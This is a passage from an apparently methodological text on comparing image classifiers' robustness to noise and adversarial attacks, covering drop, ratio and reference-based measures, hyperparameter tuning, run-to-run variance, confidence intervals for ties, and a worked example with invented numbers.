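An equal average implies that all three levels matter equally. If a camera produces the mildest noise 60% of the time, the middle level 30% and the strongest 10%, the expected drops are 6.1 and 7.9 points, and the order reverses. A tester who knows how often each level occurs can weight the drops by those frequencies. Otherwise, showing the drop at every level is safer.

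Including a noise level so strong that every model guesses also biases the mean drop, because each model's drop at that level is its clean accuracy minus the accuracy of guessing. If two models have clean accuracies of 90% and 80%, one such level out of five shifts the difference between their mean drops by two points in favour of the less accurate model.

Averages over different kinds of perturbation can hide even more. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on images altered in 133 ways. On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions that depend heavily on the image, Molmo2-8B lost about 2.1 points on average and InternVL3.5-4B lost about 3.5. But Molmo2-8B's largest single drop was 33.9 points, which was worse than InternVL3.5-4B's 30.5.

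Severity labels don't make different perturbations comparable either. A mild blur that imitates frosted glass lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on average across nine models, while a severe change in brightness lowered it by only 1.6.

Laugros and colleagues chose the perturbations for their average with this problem in mind. They removed JPEG compression and coarser brightness levels because these barely affected an ordinary network. They also kept only one of three kinds of noise, because training on any one of them raised the scores on all three from between 0.79 and 0.87 to at least 0.96, so including all three would have counted much the same ability three times.

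### Images lost and images gained

A drop is the difference between two quantities:

drop = share of images that become wrong − share of images that become right.

Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 clean images correctly. Noise makes it misclassify 100 of those 900 but corrects 20 of its 100 original errors, so it now gets 820 right, a drop of 8 points. A second network also starts with 900 correct, but noise makes it misclassify 80 of them and corrects none of its errors. The two networks have the same clean accuracy, noisy accuracy and drop, although noise changes whether the prediction is correct on 120 images for the first network and 80 for the second.

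The two networks differ in their flip rate among initially correct images, which is 100/900 (11.1%) for the first and 80/900 (8.9%) for the second.

Noise can correct an error when the misclassified image is close to a decision boundary. With two classes and a flat boundary, noise is as likely to correct that image as it is to cause an error on a correctly classified image at the same distance from the boundary. With more classes, noise can also move a misclassified image from one wrong class to another, so corrections are less common.

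If the budget of a worst-case test includes the clean image, any image the model misclassifies without perturbation also counts as wrong under attack, because the attacker can leave it unchanged. The accuracy drop therefore counts only images that go from right to wrong, with no images going from wrong to right to offset them.

A careless implementation can break this rule. Because TPGD ignores the correct label, it may push an image that the network already misclassifies into the correct class. The FashionMNIST networks that Johansson and colleagues attacked this way misclassify about 9% of clean images, so these corrections could in principle offset up to about nine percentage points of lost accuracy. The remedy is to count an image as a failure whenever the network misclassifies its clean version.

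Hendrycks and Dietterich define a related measure, the flip probability, as the share of images whose predicted label changes, whether or not the original prediction was correct. It measures stability, which can fall while accuracy rises. For example, adding batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, to VGG-19, an older network, made its predictions less stable under small perturbations but more accurate on corrupted images.

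Restricting the flip rate to initially correct images also has a drawback, because each network is then measured on a different set of images. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) applies this restriction in a study of PGD so that existing errors don't count as vulnerability. Its networks have clean accuracies from 84% to 92%. Suppose two networks at the ends of that range are tested on 100 images. Both classify the same 84 correctly, and noise flips 10% of these for each network. The more accurate network also classifies 8 harder images correctly, and noise flips half of them. Its flip rate is 12.4/92, or 13.5%, compared with 10% for the other, only because its set includes those harder images.

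Computing the flip rate only on images that all the networks classify correctly avoids this. On the 84 shared images, both networks have a flip rate of 10%. But the shared set leaves out many of the images nearest to a boundary, and it depends on which networks are compared. Five networks with 95% clean accuracy could have as few as 75% of the images in common. The constant classifier still gets a perfect flip rate of zero, so this measure also needs to be reported with clean accuracy.

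### Dividing instead of subtracting

Researchers have proposed several other ways to adjust for clean accuracy:

| Measure | Formula | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Retained-accuracy ratio | A_s / A₀ | find the share of clean accuracy that survives |
| Chance-corrected ratio | (A_s − c) / (A₀ − c) | do the same for accuracy above guessing |
| Relative corruption error | mean drop / reference network's mean drop | adjust for the difficulty of the perturbation |
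| Effective robustness | A_s − β(A₀) | compare with typical networks of the same clean accuracy |

Here c is the accuracy of guessing, and β(A₀) is the accuracy under the perturbation that networks with clean accuracy A₀ typically reach.

Laugros and colleagues score robustness by the retained-accuracy ratio. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) uses the same ratio to compare 326 ImageNet models, dividing accuracy under attack and accuracy on corrupted images each by clean accuracy. A model that falls from 90% to 45% accuracy and one that falls from 60% to 30% both score 0.50, although their drops are 45 and 30 points.

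In a worst-case test, the ratio of perturbed to clean accuracy is exactly the share of initially correct images that the network still classifies correctly. Under noise, the ratio also counts images that the network got wrong when clean but gets right with noise added. A network that loses 100 of its 900 correct images and gains 20 has a ratio of 0.91, although only 89% of its initially correct images stay correct.

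The lowest ratio a network is likely to reach also differs between the two tests. Laugros and colleagues used five classes of equal size, so a network reduced to guessing by noise would score about 20%. Their ordinary network scored 83% on clean images, so its ratio under noise would fall no lower than about 0.24. An attack can push the ratio to zero, as PGD did for this network. A ratio of 0.3 would therefore be close to total failure under noise, but a good result under a strong attack.

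The chance-corrected ratio is zero when noise reduces accuracy to chance. With c at 20%, the correction lowers the ordinary network's score under Gaussian noise from 0.81 to 0.75. For the constant classifier, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which is reasonable because that classifier has no above-chance accuracy to lose. An attack can push accuracy well below chance and make the corrected ratio negative, so the plain ratio is better for attacks.

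Saxena and colleagues measure c by having the model answer from the text without the image. They divide the drop by A₀ − c, which gives one minus the chance-corrected ratio. Gemma-3-12B lost about 2.8 points on average on MMBench and 2.6 on MMMU-Pro, whose questions are harder and depend more on the text. These similar drops are 6% of what the image contributes on MMBench and 24% on MMMU-Pro.

The correction becomes unstable when A₀ is close to c. Qwen3-VL-4B gained only 7.1 points from the images on MMMU-Pro, and its average score was −6.8%, which would mean that altering the images improved its answers. The improvement is about 0.5 percentage points, or between two and three of the 532 questions. All 133 drops use the same clean score, so averaging them can't remove an error in that score.

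### Comparing with a reference network

Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to average over corruptions that differ in difficulty. For each one, they divide a network's total error over five severities by that of AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012. The mean corruption error averages these ratios over fifteen corruptions. The relative version first subtracts each network's clean error, so for a single corruption it is

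relative corruption error = network's mean drop / AlexNet's mean drop.

For Gaussian noise alone, this gives the same ranking as the mean drop, because AlexNet's drop is the same for every network compared. The ranking can change only when the measure averages several corruptions.

ResNet-50 has a mean corruption error of 76.7%, compared with 100% for AlexNet. Its relative mean corruption error is 105.0%, so corruption reduces its accuracy slightly more than it reduces AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that robustness barely changed between the two networks, and that better clean accuracy explained most of the apparent progress.

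That conclusion is open to the same objection as the drop. AlexNet has a clean accuracy of 56.5%, and ResNet-50 has 76.1%. If a corruption reduced both to 10%, ResNet-50 would get a relative score of 142% even though the two networks were equally accurate on the corrupted images.

This objection applies less to their comparison of ResNet-50 with DenseNet-121. DenseNet-121 has a slightly higher clean error, 25.6% compared with 23.9%, but both measures favour it, with a lower mean corruption error of 73.4% and a lower relative score of 92.8%. The difference in clean accuracy therefore can't explain the lower mean corruption error.

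The choice of reference network can reverse a ranking, although Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline would do in place of AlexNet. Suppose network X loses 5 points under noise and 20 under blur, while network Y loses 10 and 12. If each drop is divided by that of a reference that loses 10 and 40 points, X averages 50% and Y 65%. With a reference that loses 20 points on each, X averages 62.5% and Y 55%. The ranking changes because dividing by a smaller drop gives that corruption more weight in the average.

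*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) objects to this dependence, arguing that a score for comparing architectures should come from the model itself, without a chosen reference network. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026), also about failing sensors, keeps a reference but replaces the network with a predictor that always outputs the average value. The reference error is then the same for every kind of failure, so no kind gets extra weight and harder kinds still look harder.

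A relative score can make a weak classifier look robust. *RECAP* (Zhang, 2026) tested a classifier that matches activity patterns in an untrained network against a stored template for each digit. On corrupted MNIST images, this classifier had the lowest relative mean corruption error, at 34.1%, compared with 52.1% for a plain fully connected network and 99.9% for ResNet-18. However, its clean error was 11.7%, compared with 1.9% for the fully connected network and 0.9% for ResNet-18.

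Under shot noise, the relative scores are 5% for RECAP and 10% for the fully connected network. AlexNet's clean error is 2.1%, so its accuracy can drop by at most 97.9 points. The difference between 5% and 10% of that drop is less than six points, even allowing for rounding. But RECAP's clean accuracy is 9.8 points lower, so the fully connected network must classify more of the noisy digits correctly. Zhang acknowledges RECAP's lower clean accuracy and doesn't present it as a replacement for deep networks, but a reader who saw only the relative scores would choose RECAP, which makes more mistakes.

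### Comparing with typical networks

Effective robustness replaces the assumption that clean gains carry over point for point with a measured trend. Taori and colleagues plotted the clean accuracy of 78 standard ImageNet networks against their accuracy on new photographs. After rescaling both axes, they fitted a straight line, which gives β. The effective robustness of any other network is its height above this line:

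effective robustness = A_s − β(A₀).

Effective robustness can be smaller than the reduction in the drop. Suppose standard networks with 70% clean accuracy typically score 40% under noise, and those with 80% typically score 55%. If a regulariser raises a network's clean accuracy from 70% to 80% and its accuracy under noise from 40% to 57%, the drop falls from 30 points to 23. But standard networks with 80% clean accuracy typically have a drop of 25 points, so the effective robustness is only 2 points.

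A network can have a positive value without being more accurate under the perturbation. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the change in accuracy under the perturbation when a training method is added. They want a useful method to score above zero on both measures.

Adversarial training failed this requirement when each network was scored on its worst frame from each short sequence of nearly identical video frames. On one dataset, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points, so they did better than their low clean accuracy would predict. But the relative robustness of the ResNet-50 versions averaged −8.5 points, meaning that they got more of these frames wrong than ordinarily trained versions did.

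Fitting the line requires many comparable networks, which a study of five regularisers on KMNIST won't have. The line is also of little use for strong attacks, because ordinary networks score about zero under them whatever their clean accuracy. β is then about zero too, so effective robustness is just the accuracy under attack.

*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) shows that a ratio and a fitted line can give opposite results. Ponnock trained small image classifiers to copy another network's internal attention patterns, then tested them on drawings, artworks and unusual photographs. Across fifteen runs that stopped at different times, later stopping correlated with a higher retained-accuracy ratio (0.98). With the fitted line, the correlation was negative, between −0.56 and −0.85 depending on which networks set the trend. Ponnock calls the ratio "effective robustness",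 but Taori and colleagues define that term differently.

Both results can be true because the later networks were more accurate on the altered images, but by less than the line predicted from their higher clean accuracy. Ponnock cautions that the line was fitted to at most 24 networks, too few to determine it well, and that all of them had clean accuracies between about 82% and 89%.

When networks have equal clean accuracy, the drop, the ratio, effective robustness and plain accuracy under the perturbation all rank them in the same order. Ponnock's main comparisons use versions saved during training that have nearly equal clean accuracy.

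### Keeping noise and attack apart

Chun and colleagues' ImageNet table includes an overall average of the error on clean images, under FGSM, on partly covered images and under four groups of corruptions. The averages for Mixup (61.5%) and CutMix (62.1%) are close, but Mixup's error is 7.8 points lower under noise, while CutMix's is 6.6 points lower under FGSM and 14.1 points lower on covered images.

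Averaging the drops under noise and attack also hides how they differ. A network that loses 10 points under noise and 40 under attack has the same mean as one that loses 25 under each. The mean also depends on σ and ε, and there is no fixed conversion between the two. Raising ε until the attack succeeds on every image would make the attack drop equal to the clean accuracy, which could outweigh any difference between networks under noise.

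Even two attacks shouldn't be averaged in a worst-case test. Hesse and colleagues take the geometric mean of the accuracies under FGSM and PGD, so a network with 50% accuracy under FGSM and 2% under PGD gets 10%, although its worst-case accuracy is at most 2%. They report that AutoAttack led to very similar conclusions across their models, but the 10% figure would still overstate that network's worst-case accuracy. They keep attacks and corruptions as separate dimensions before combining them with accuracy, calibration and other qualities in an overall score.

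A paper should report clean accuracy, accuracy under the perturbation, and the drop between them for each test and perturbation strength. It should never average the drops under noise and attack into one score.

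## Setting up a comparison that can show a difference in rank

A tester has to choose σ and ε before measuring the drops under noise and attack. No fixed ratio relates the two, even for a single image and a flat boundary. By the earlier formula, if noise with σ = 0.1 causes errors 1% of the time, an ℓ2 attack needs a budget of 0.23, but if the error rate is 10%, the attack needs only 0.13. Curved boundaries and ℓ∞ budgets change the ratio again.

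### Matching the strength of noise and attack

One way to match the noise and the attack is to give them the same norm. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) did this with seven detectors of AI-generated images. They used PGD to compute perturbations that fooled six detectors at once, then tested these on the seventh. As a control, they added Gaussian noise with σ equal to the attack's ℓ∞ budget, ε, and limited the change in each pixel to ε. By their measure, the noise succeeded 9.8–15.9% of the time and the attack 64.8–86.8%.

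These percentages are relative falls in AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random generated image a higher score than a random real one, not shares of images. Noise that destroyed all the useful information would leave AUROC near 0.5, so a detector that starts at 0.9 could lose at most about 44% of it. The attack perturbs both kinds of image and can push AUROC to zero, a 100% fall. Limiting the noise to ±ε also reduces its standard deviation to 0.72ε. But the noise lowered AUROC by far less than the possible 44%, and the attack was weaker than the worst case. When Eddoubi and colleagues attacked each detector directly at ε = 16/255, AUROC fell by at least 93.7%.

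Giving the noise and the attack equal norms is a poor way to rank regularisers, because one of the two tests is usually too weak or too strong to separate them. For example, an ℓ2 attack with the same norm as typical noise at σ = 0.1 would defeat practically any CIFAR-10 network. Equal norms are still useful for showing that an attack does damage through its direction and not just its size.

Matching by damage avoids this by setting σ and ε so that the unregularised network loses the same number of points on both tests, say 30. If a regulariser then reduces the noise drop to 12 points and the attack drop to 27, it has removed 60% of the damage from noise but only 10% from the attack. This comparison can show that a regulariser protects more against one perturbation than the other, but not whether either strength occurs in practice. The match also holds only for that reference network at that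 level of damage, so the tester should average over several unregularised runs and repeat the comparison at more than one level.

A tester can also take the strengths from the application, setting σ to a camera's measured noise and ε to the largest change an attacker could make without anyone noticing. For each common perturbation, Laugros and colleagues set the lower limit at the strength where an ordinary network's accuracy began to fall, and the upper limit at the strength where the change visibly disturbed a person. Strengths taken from an application show which regulariser to deploy there, but if all the regularisers tie, the application may be too easy to separate them.

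These choices only determine which values of σ or ε the tester looks at, which matters when the curves cross. They don't change the order of the regularisers at a given value.

### Whole curves

Crossings are common enough to be a practical problem. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, measured the error of published CIFAR-10 networks under PGD at three ℓ∞ budgets:

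| Training | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60% | 99% | 100% |
| Adversarial | 38% | 68% | 92% |
| Robust loss | 43% | 57% | 73% |
| Margin penalty and adversarial | 42% | 63% | 84% |
| Margin penalty for several norms | 54% | 74% | 91% |

Adversarial training has the lowest error at the smallest budget and the highest of the four robust methods at the largest. Its last place depends on a single point and one network per method, but it also goes from 5 points ahead of the robust loss to 19 behind, which is much harder to dismiss. Part of its lead at the smallest budget may come from better clean accuracy, since these errors include mistakes on unaltered images.

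Risse and colleagues also prove that, for any two separate sets of budgets, one can construct a dataset and two classifiers such that one classifier is better at every budget in the first set and the other is better at every budget in the second. Comparing classifiers at a single budget can therefore mislead, yet 12 of the 22 adversarial robustness papers they surveyed, all from conferences in 2019 and 2020, reported results for only one budget.

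A full curve can also show that a method is tuned to the test. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, the error of networks trained with a margin penalty began to rise at a different rate near the training budget. Risse and colleagues suggest that training may have moved the decision boundaries just beyond that budget.

Some parts of a curve can't help rank the networks, such as the small budgets at which the defended networks of Johnson and Rim performed almost equally. A tester should leave out levels where every network is still at its clean accuracy, or where every network has fallen to chance (or to zero under attack). The tester should set the rule for this before looking at the ranking, because otherwise they could drop whichever levels contradict the result they want.

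### Tuning

The weight λ of a penalty can matter as much as the type of penalty. Here are two invented regularisers, P and Q, each trained at three values of λ:

| Regulariser and λ | Clean accuracy | Under noise | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, 0.001 | 92% | 66% | 12% |
| P, 0.01 | 91% | 75% | 30% |
| P, 0.1 | 86% | 73% | 45% |
| Q, 0.001 | 91% | 70% | 20% |
| Q, 0.01 | 90% | 73% | 32% |
| Q, 0.1 | 85% | 70% | 40% |

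Selecting λ by clean accuracy gives 0.001 for both regularisers, and Q does better than P under both noise and attack. Selecting it by noise accuracy gives 0.01, and P does better under noise but Q does better under attack. Selecting it by attack accuracy gives 0.1, and P does better under both. The same six networks can support three different conclusions, and subtracting clean accuracy doesn't change any of them.

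Plotting each score against clean accuracy gives a clearer comparison than any of the three rules. If we join the points for each regulariser with straight lines, P is better than Q on both tests at every clean accuracy that both lines cover. Q ranked above P under the first rule only because Q's weakest setting penalised the network more than P's did.

If a paper reports one λ per method, it should select λ by the same rule for every method and test the same networks against both noise and attack. Tuning one network for noise and another for attack, then reporting both under one name, would present results from two classifiers as if they came from one.

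Every method also needs an equally large search. Johansson and colleagues tried 16 combinations of settings for each penalty on KMNIST and FashionMNIST. An ordinary network has no λ, so the same grid contains only four distinct combinations for it. The researchers also appear to have selected settings and reported accuracy on the same images. If all combinations were equally good and each score had an independent random error of 0.3 points, the best of 16 would look 0.53 points better than it was, and the best of four 0.31 points. This 0.2-point advantage is too small to explain the penalties' gains on KMNIST, but it is close to weight decay's lead of 0.3 points on FashionMNIST. Choosing the settings on a separate validation set removes this bias.

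The unregularised network should be trained with the same care. Kihara and colleagues found that learning from event cameras improved accuracy under weak attacks. When they retrained both networks with a stronger modern recipe, including Mixup and label smoothing, the advantage under attack disappeared but the advantage under high-frequency noise remained. With only the original baseline, they would have credited event data with a gain that ordinary augmentation also provides.

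### How much scores vary

With 10,000 test images and 90% accuracy, the sampling error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000), or 0.3 percentage points. This is how much the score would typically change with a different set of test images. Retraining the network also changes the score. In the 500 CIFAR-10 runs of *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021), accuracies around 90.5% were as common as those around 91.0%.

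Clean accuracy is the easiest measure to compare across training runs. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same CIFAR-10 network 60,000 times, changing only the random seed. The standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.15 percentage points after 64 passes through the data and 0.56 after four. After long training, most of the variation came from chance differences on particular test images. The best quarter of networks on one half of the test set beat the average by only 0.02 points on the other half.

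Variation can be much larger on altered images. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports results for 50 ResNet-50 networks that also differed only in their seed. The corruptions are at the highest severity in ImageNet-C:

| Test images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
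| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Reduced contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

For pixelation, the sampling error on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images is only about 0.2 points, so more images would barely help. The networks' clean accuracy also didn't reliably predict which would do well on the altered images. A tester therefore has to measure the spread between runs under each perturbation rather than infer it from the clean scores.

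Le and Cao (2026) report an even larger figure in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*. They trained ten MNIST networks whose clean accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 points. For each network, they counted how many of 100 images a program could prove safe from any ℓ∞ change up to 0.007. The average was 54%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. None of the 11 papers on certified robustness they surveyed gave confidence intervals, and the largest improvement in any of them was 9.85 points.

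This spread probably reflects differences in what the program could prove more than differences in resistance to attacks. The program had five minutes per image, and an image without a proof may still be safe. An ℓ∞ change of 0.007 has an ℓ2 length of at most 0.2 on MNIST, and Johnson and Rim's undefended network lost less than one point to attacks of about that length. A spread of 29 points should therefore not be expected under PGD, but Le and Cao's call for confidence intervals is sound.

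### Pairing images and counting runs

Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, combine both sources of error. For two methods A and B tested on the same n images, the standard error of the difference is given by

SE² = (s_A² + s_B² − 2 r s_A s_B)/n + δ_A² + δ_B².

Here s is the standard deviation of a method's scores across images, r is the correlation between the two methods' scores, and δ is the standard deviation between training runs. In their simulations, when δ was one point, two methods had to differ by more than three points to support a confident claim that one was better.

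That threshold applies to single networks. Averaging R runs per method divides each δ² by R. The threshold may also be somewhat too high, as Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge for large test sets. They took δ from studies with at most 188 test images, where much of the variation between runs may be the kind of luck Jordan found.

The correlation term is the reason to test all methods on the same images. Suppose two networks, A and B, each classify about 90% of 10,000 images correctly, with 300 images that only A gets right and 200 that only B gets right. A leads by one percentage point, with a standard error of √500/10,000, or 0.22 points. If the networks had been tested on different images, the standard error would be 0.42 points. Using the same noise draws for all methods helps in the same way, so the tester should save the noisy images or the random seed that produced them.

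Adversarial images, by contrast, must be made separately for each network. One of Johnson and Rim's adversarially trained networks scored 94.9% against AutoAttack, but 97.3% on adversarial images made for a second network trained the same way and 98.5% on images made for an ordinary network. A shared set of attacked images would therefore have overstated its robustness by two to four percentage points.

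It's safer to treat two methods' runs as independent than as matched pairs, even when they share a training seed. Jordan confirmed an earlier finding that changing a single bit of the starting parameters can produce as much variation as a new seed, and switching regularisers changes far more than one bit.

### What counts as a tie

Johansson and colleagues saw no large difference between their penalties under noise. That is weaker than showing that the penalties tie, since a study with few runs can easily miss a real difference. To establish a tie, the tester must first decide how small a difference would be unimportant, say two points, and then compute a confidence interval for the difference. There are three main outcomes:

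- If the interval excludes zero, the methods differ.
- If it lies entirely between −2 and +2, they tie.
- If it contains zero but extends beyond the margin, the result is undecided.

An interval from 0.3 to 1.1 meets the first two conditions. The difference is real but too small to matter by the tester's standard.

Showing that two methods tie takes more runs than people might expect. If drops vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, five runs per method give a 95% interval of about ±2.2 points for the difference between methods, which is too wide to fit inside a two-point margin even if the measured difference is zero. With ten runs per method, the interval shrinks to about ±1.4 points.

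### Correlating two rankings

A rank correlation summarises how well two orders agree. For n methods without ties, Spearman's version is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a method's ranks on the two tests. It is 1 when the orders are identical and −1 when they are exactly opposite. Kendall's version instead takes the share of pairs that both tests put in the same order and subtracts the share that they put in opposite orders.

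Four networks from Kihara and colleagues show how fragile a rank correlation can be with so few methods. The ordinary network lost 29.6 points under high-frequency noise, and the area under its PGD accuracy curve was 6.2. The corresponding figures were 12.2 and 8.9 for a network that learned from event data, 10.7 and 10.2 for one that learned from imitation event data, and 1.5 and 24.1 for an adversarially trained one. Both tests give the same order, so ρ is 1. But four methods have only 24 possible orders, so two unrelated rankings would agree perfectly one time in 24. If retraining swapped the two middle networks on one test, ρ would fall to 0.8, which unrelated rankings reach or exceed one time in six.

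Large benchmarks of architectures can estimate such correlations much more precisely. *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (2023) correlates clean accuracy with accuracy under attacks and corruptions for every distinct architecture in NAS-Bench-201, a standard collection of small networks. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) covers 6,466 architectures, each adversarially trained. In the 2024 benchmark, rankings by clean and attacked accuracy agree well among the weaker networks but less well among the best ones. So two rankings can correlate highly across thousands of networks and still disagree about the few that anyone would use.

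Averaging ranks over datasets has similar problems. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026), in *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, compared four small architectures on seven medical datasets, with five runs on each. They ranked the architectures on every dataset and averaged the ranks, so lower is better:

| Architecture | Clean | Common corruptions | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZACH-ViT | 1.57 | 1.57 | 2.29 |
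| TransMIL | 1.71 | 2.00 | 2.86 |
| ABMIL | 3.29 | 3.14 | 2.00 |
| Minimal-ViT | 3.43 | 3.29 | 2.86 |

ABMIL moves from third under corruptions to first under PGD, but the PGD order could easily be chance. Many of the PGD scores are close to zero, and ranks don't reflect how close the scores are to each other. On a dataset of skin images, ZACH-ViT scored 0.074 and ABMIL 0.073, with standard deviations of 0.015 and 0.026, yet that gap counts as a full rank. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero ran no significance tests. A Friedman test, which checks whether average ranks differ more than chance would produce, gives a p-value of about 0.5 for the PGD column and 0.03 for the corruptions.

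The reversal also depends on the measure. ABMIL kept the largest share of its clean performance both under the corruptions (96%) and under PGD (30%). Only one of the five corruptions was Gaussian noise, so the study doesn't show how the architectures rank under Gaussian noise alone.

### A worked comparison

All the numbers in this example are invented. It compares three regularisers, A, B and C, on 10,000 colour images in ten classes. A paper could report the set-up like this:

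| Item | What to report | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | σ and its scale, clipping, draws | σ = 0.07 on the 0-to-1 scale, clipped, ten draws shared by all networks |
| Attack | norm, ε, method and settings | ℓ∞, ε = 0.5/255, standard AutoAttack on each network |
| Matching | how σ and ε were chosen | the unregularised network loses 30 points on each test |
| Tuning | search, selection rule, images used | eight settings per method, lowest clean loss, 5,000 separate images |
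| Runs | number per method | five |
| Tie margin | size, fixed in advance | two points |
| Results | clean accuracy, perturbed accuracy and drop | the tables below |

A full study would repeat the comparison at several values of σ and ε. Each cell here gives accuracy on clean images, under noise and under attack, in per cent:

| Run | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.0 / 80.0 / 64.5 | 91.0 / 78.7 / 70.4 | 90.2 / 74.8 / 70.7 |
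| 2 | 92.4 / 79.7 / 63.4 | 91.3 / 78.2 / 69.2 | 89.7 / 73.1 / 73.3 |
| 3 | 91.8 / 80.5 / 66.8 | 90.8 / 78.9 / 72.6 | 90.1 / 73.9 / 69.5 |
| 4 | 92.2 / 79.8 / 64.2 | 91.5 / 78.7 / 70.5 | 89.9 / 74.4 / 72.9 |
| 5 | 92.1 / 80.5 / 66.6 | 90.9 / 79.0 / 72.8 | 90.1 / 73.8 / 71.1 |

Measuring each run's drops from its own clean accuracy gives these means and standard deviations:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
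| Clean accuracy | 92.1% | 91.1% | 90.0% |
| Drop under noise | 12.0 ± 0.6 | 12.4 ± 0.5 | 16.0 ± 0.5 |
| Drop under attack | 27.0 ± 1.7 | 20.0 ± 1.8 | 18.5 ± 1.8 |

For five runs per method, the 95% interval for a difference between two mean drops is

difference ± 2.31 × √((s₁² + s₂²)/5),

where s₁ and s₂ are the two standard deviations and 2.31 comes from the t distribution with eight degrees of freedom. A negative difference means that the first method named loses less accuracy:

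| Difference in drop | Noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| B − A | −0.4 to 1.2: tie | −9.5 to −4.5: B better |
| C − A | 3.2 to 4.8: A better | −11.0 to −6.0: C better |
| C − B | 2.8 to 4.4: B better | −4.1 to 1.1: undecided |

Under noise, A and B tie, and both are ahead of C. Under attack, B and C are both ahead of A, but there isn't enough data to rank B against C. The order of A and C therefore reverses between the tests, while A and B tie under noise and differ under attack.

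With six intervals, the chance of at least one false difference could be as high as 30%. Replacing 2.31 with 3.48 lowers that maximum to 5% and leaves all six conclusions unchanged. The intervals include variation from retraining but not from the choice of test images. To include both, the tester can resample the images many times, keeping the clean, noisy and attacked versions of each image together, and add the resulting variance. If this added a standard error of 0.3 points, the interval for the tie under noise would widen to about −0.7 to 1.5, still inside the margin.

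Ranking the methods by mean drop alone gives A, B, C under noise and C, B, A under attack, so ρ is −1. If methods whose drops are too uncertain to tell apart share a rank, ρ is only −0.5.

B and C average 71.1% and 71.5% accuracy under attack, so C's average drop is 1.5 points smaller mostly because its clean accuracy is lower. If the tester still wants to know which method has the smaller drop, about 12 runs of each would narrow the interval to ±1.5 points.
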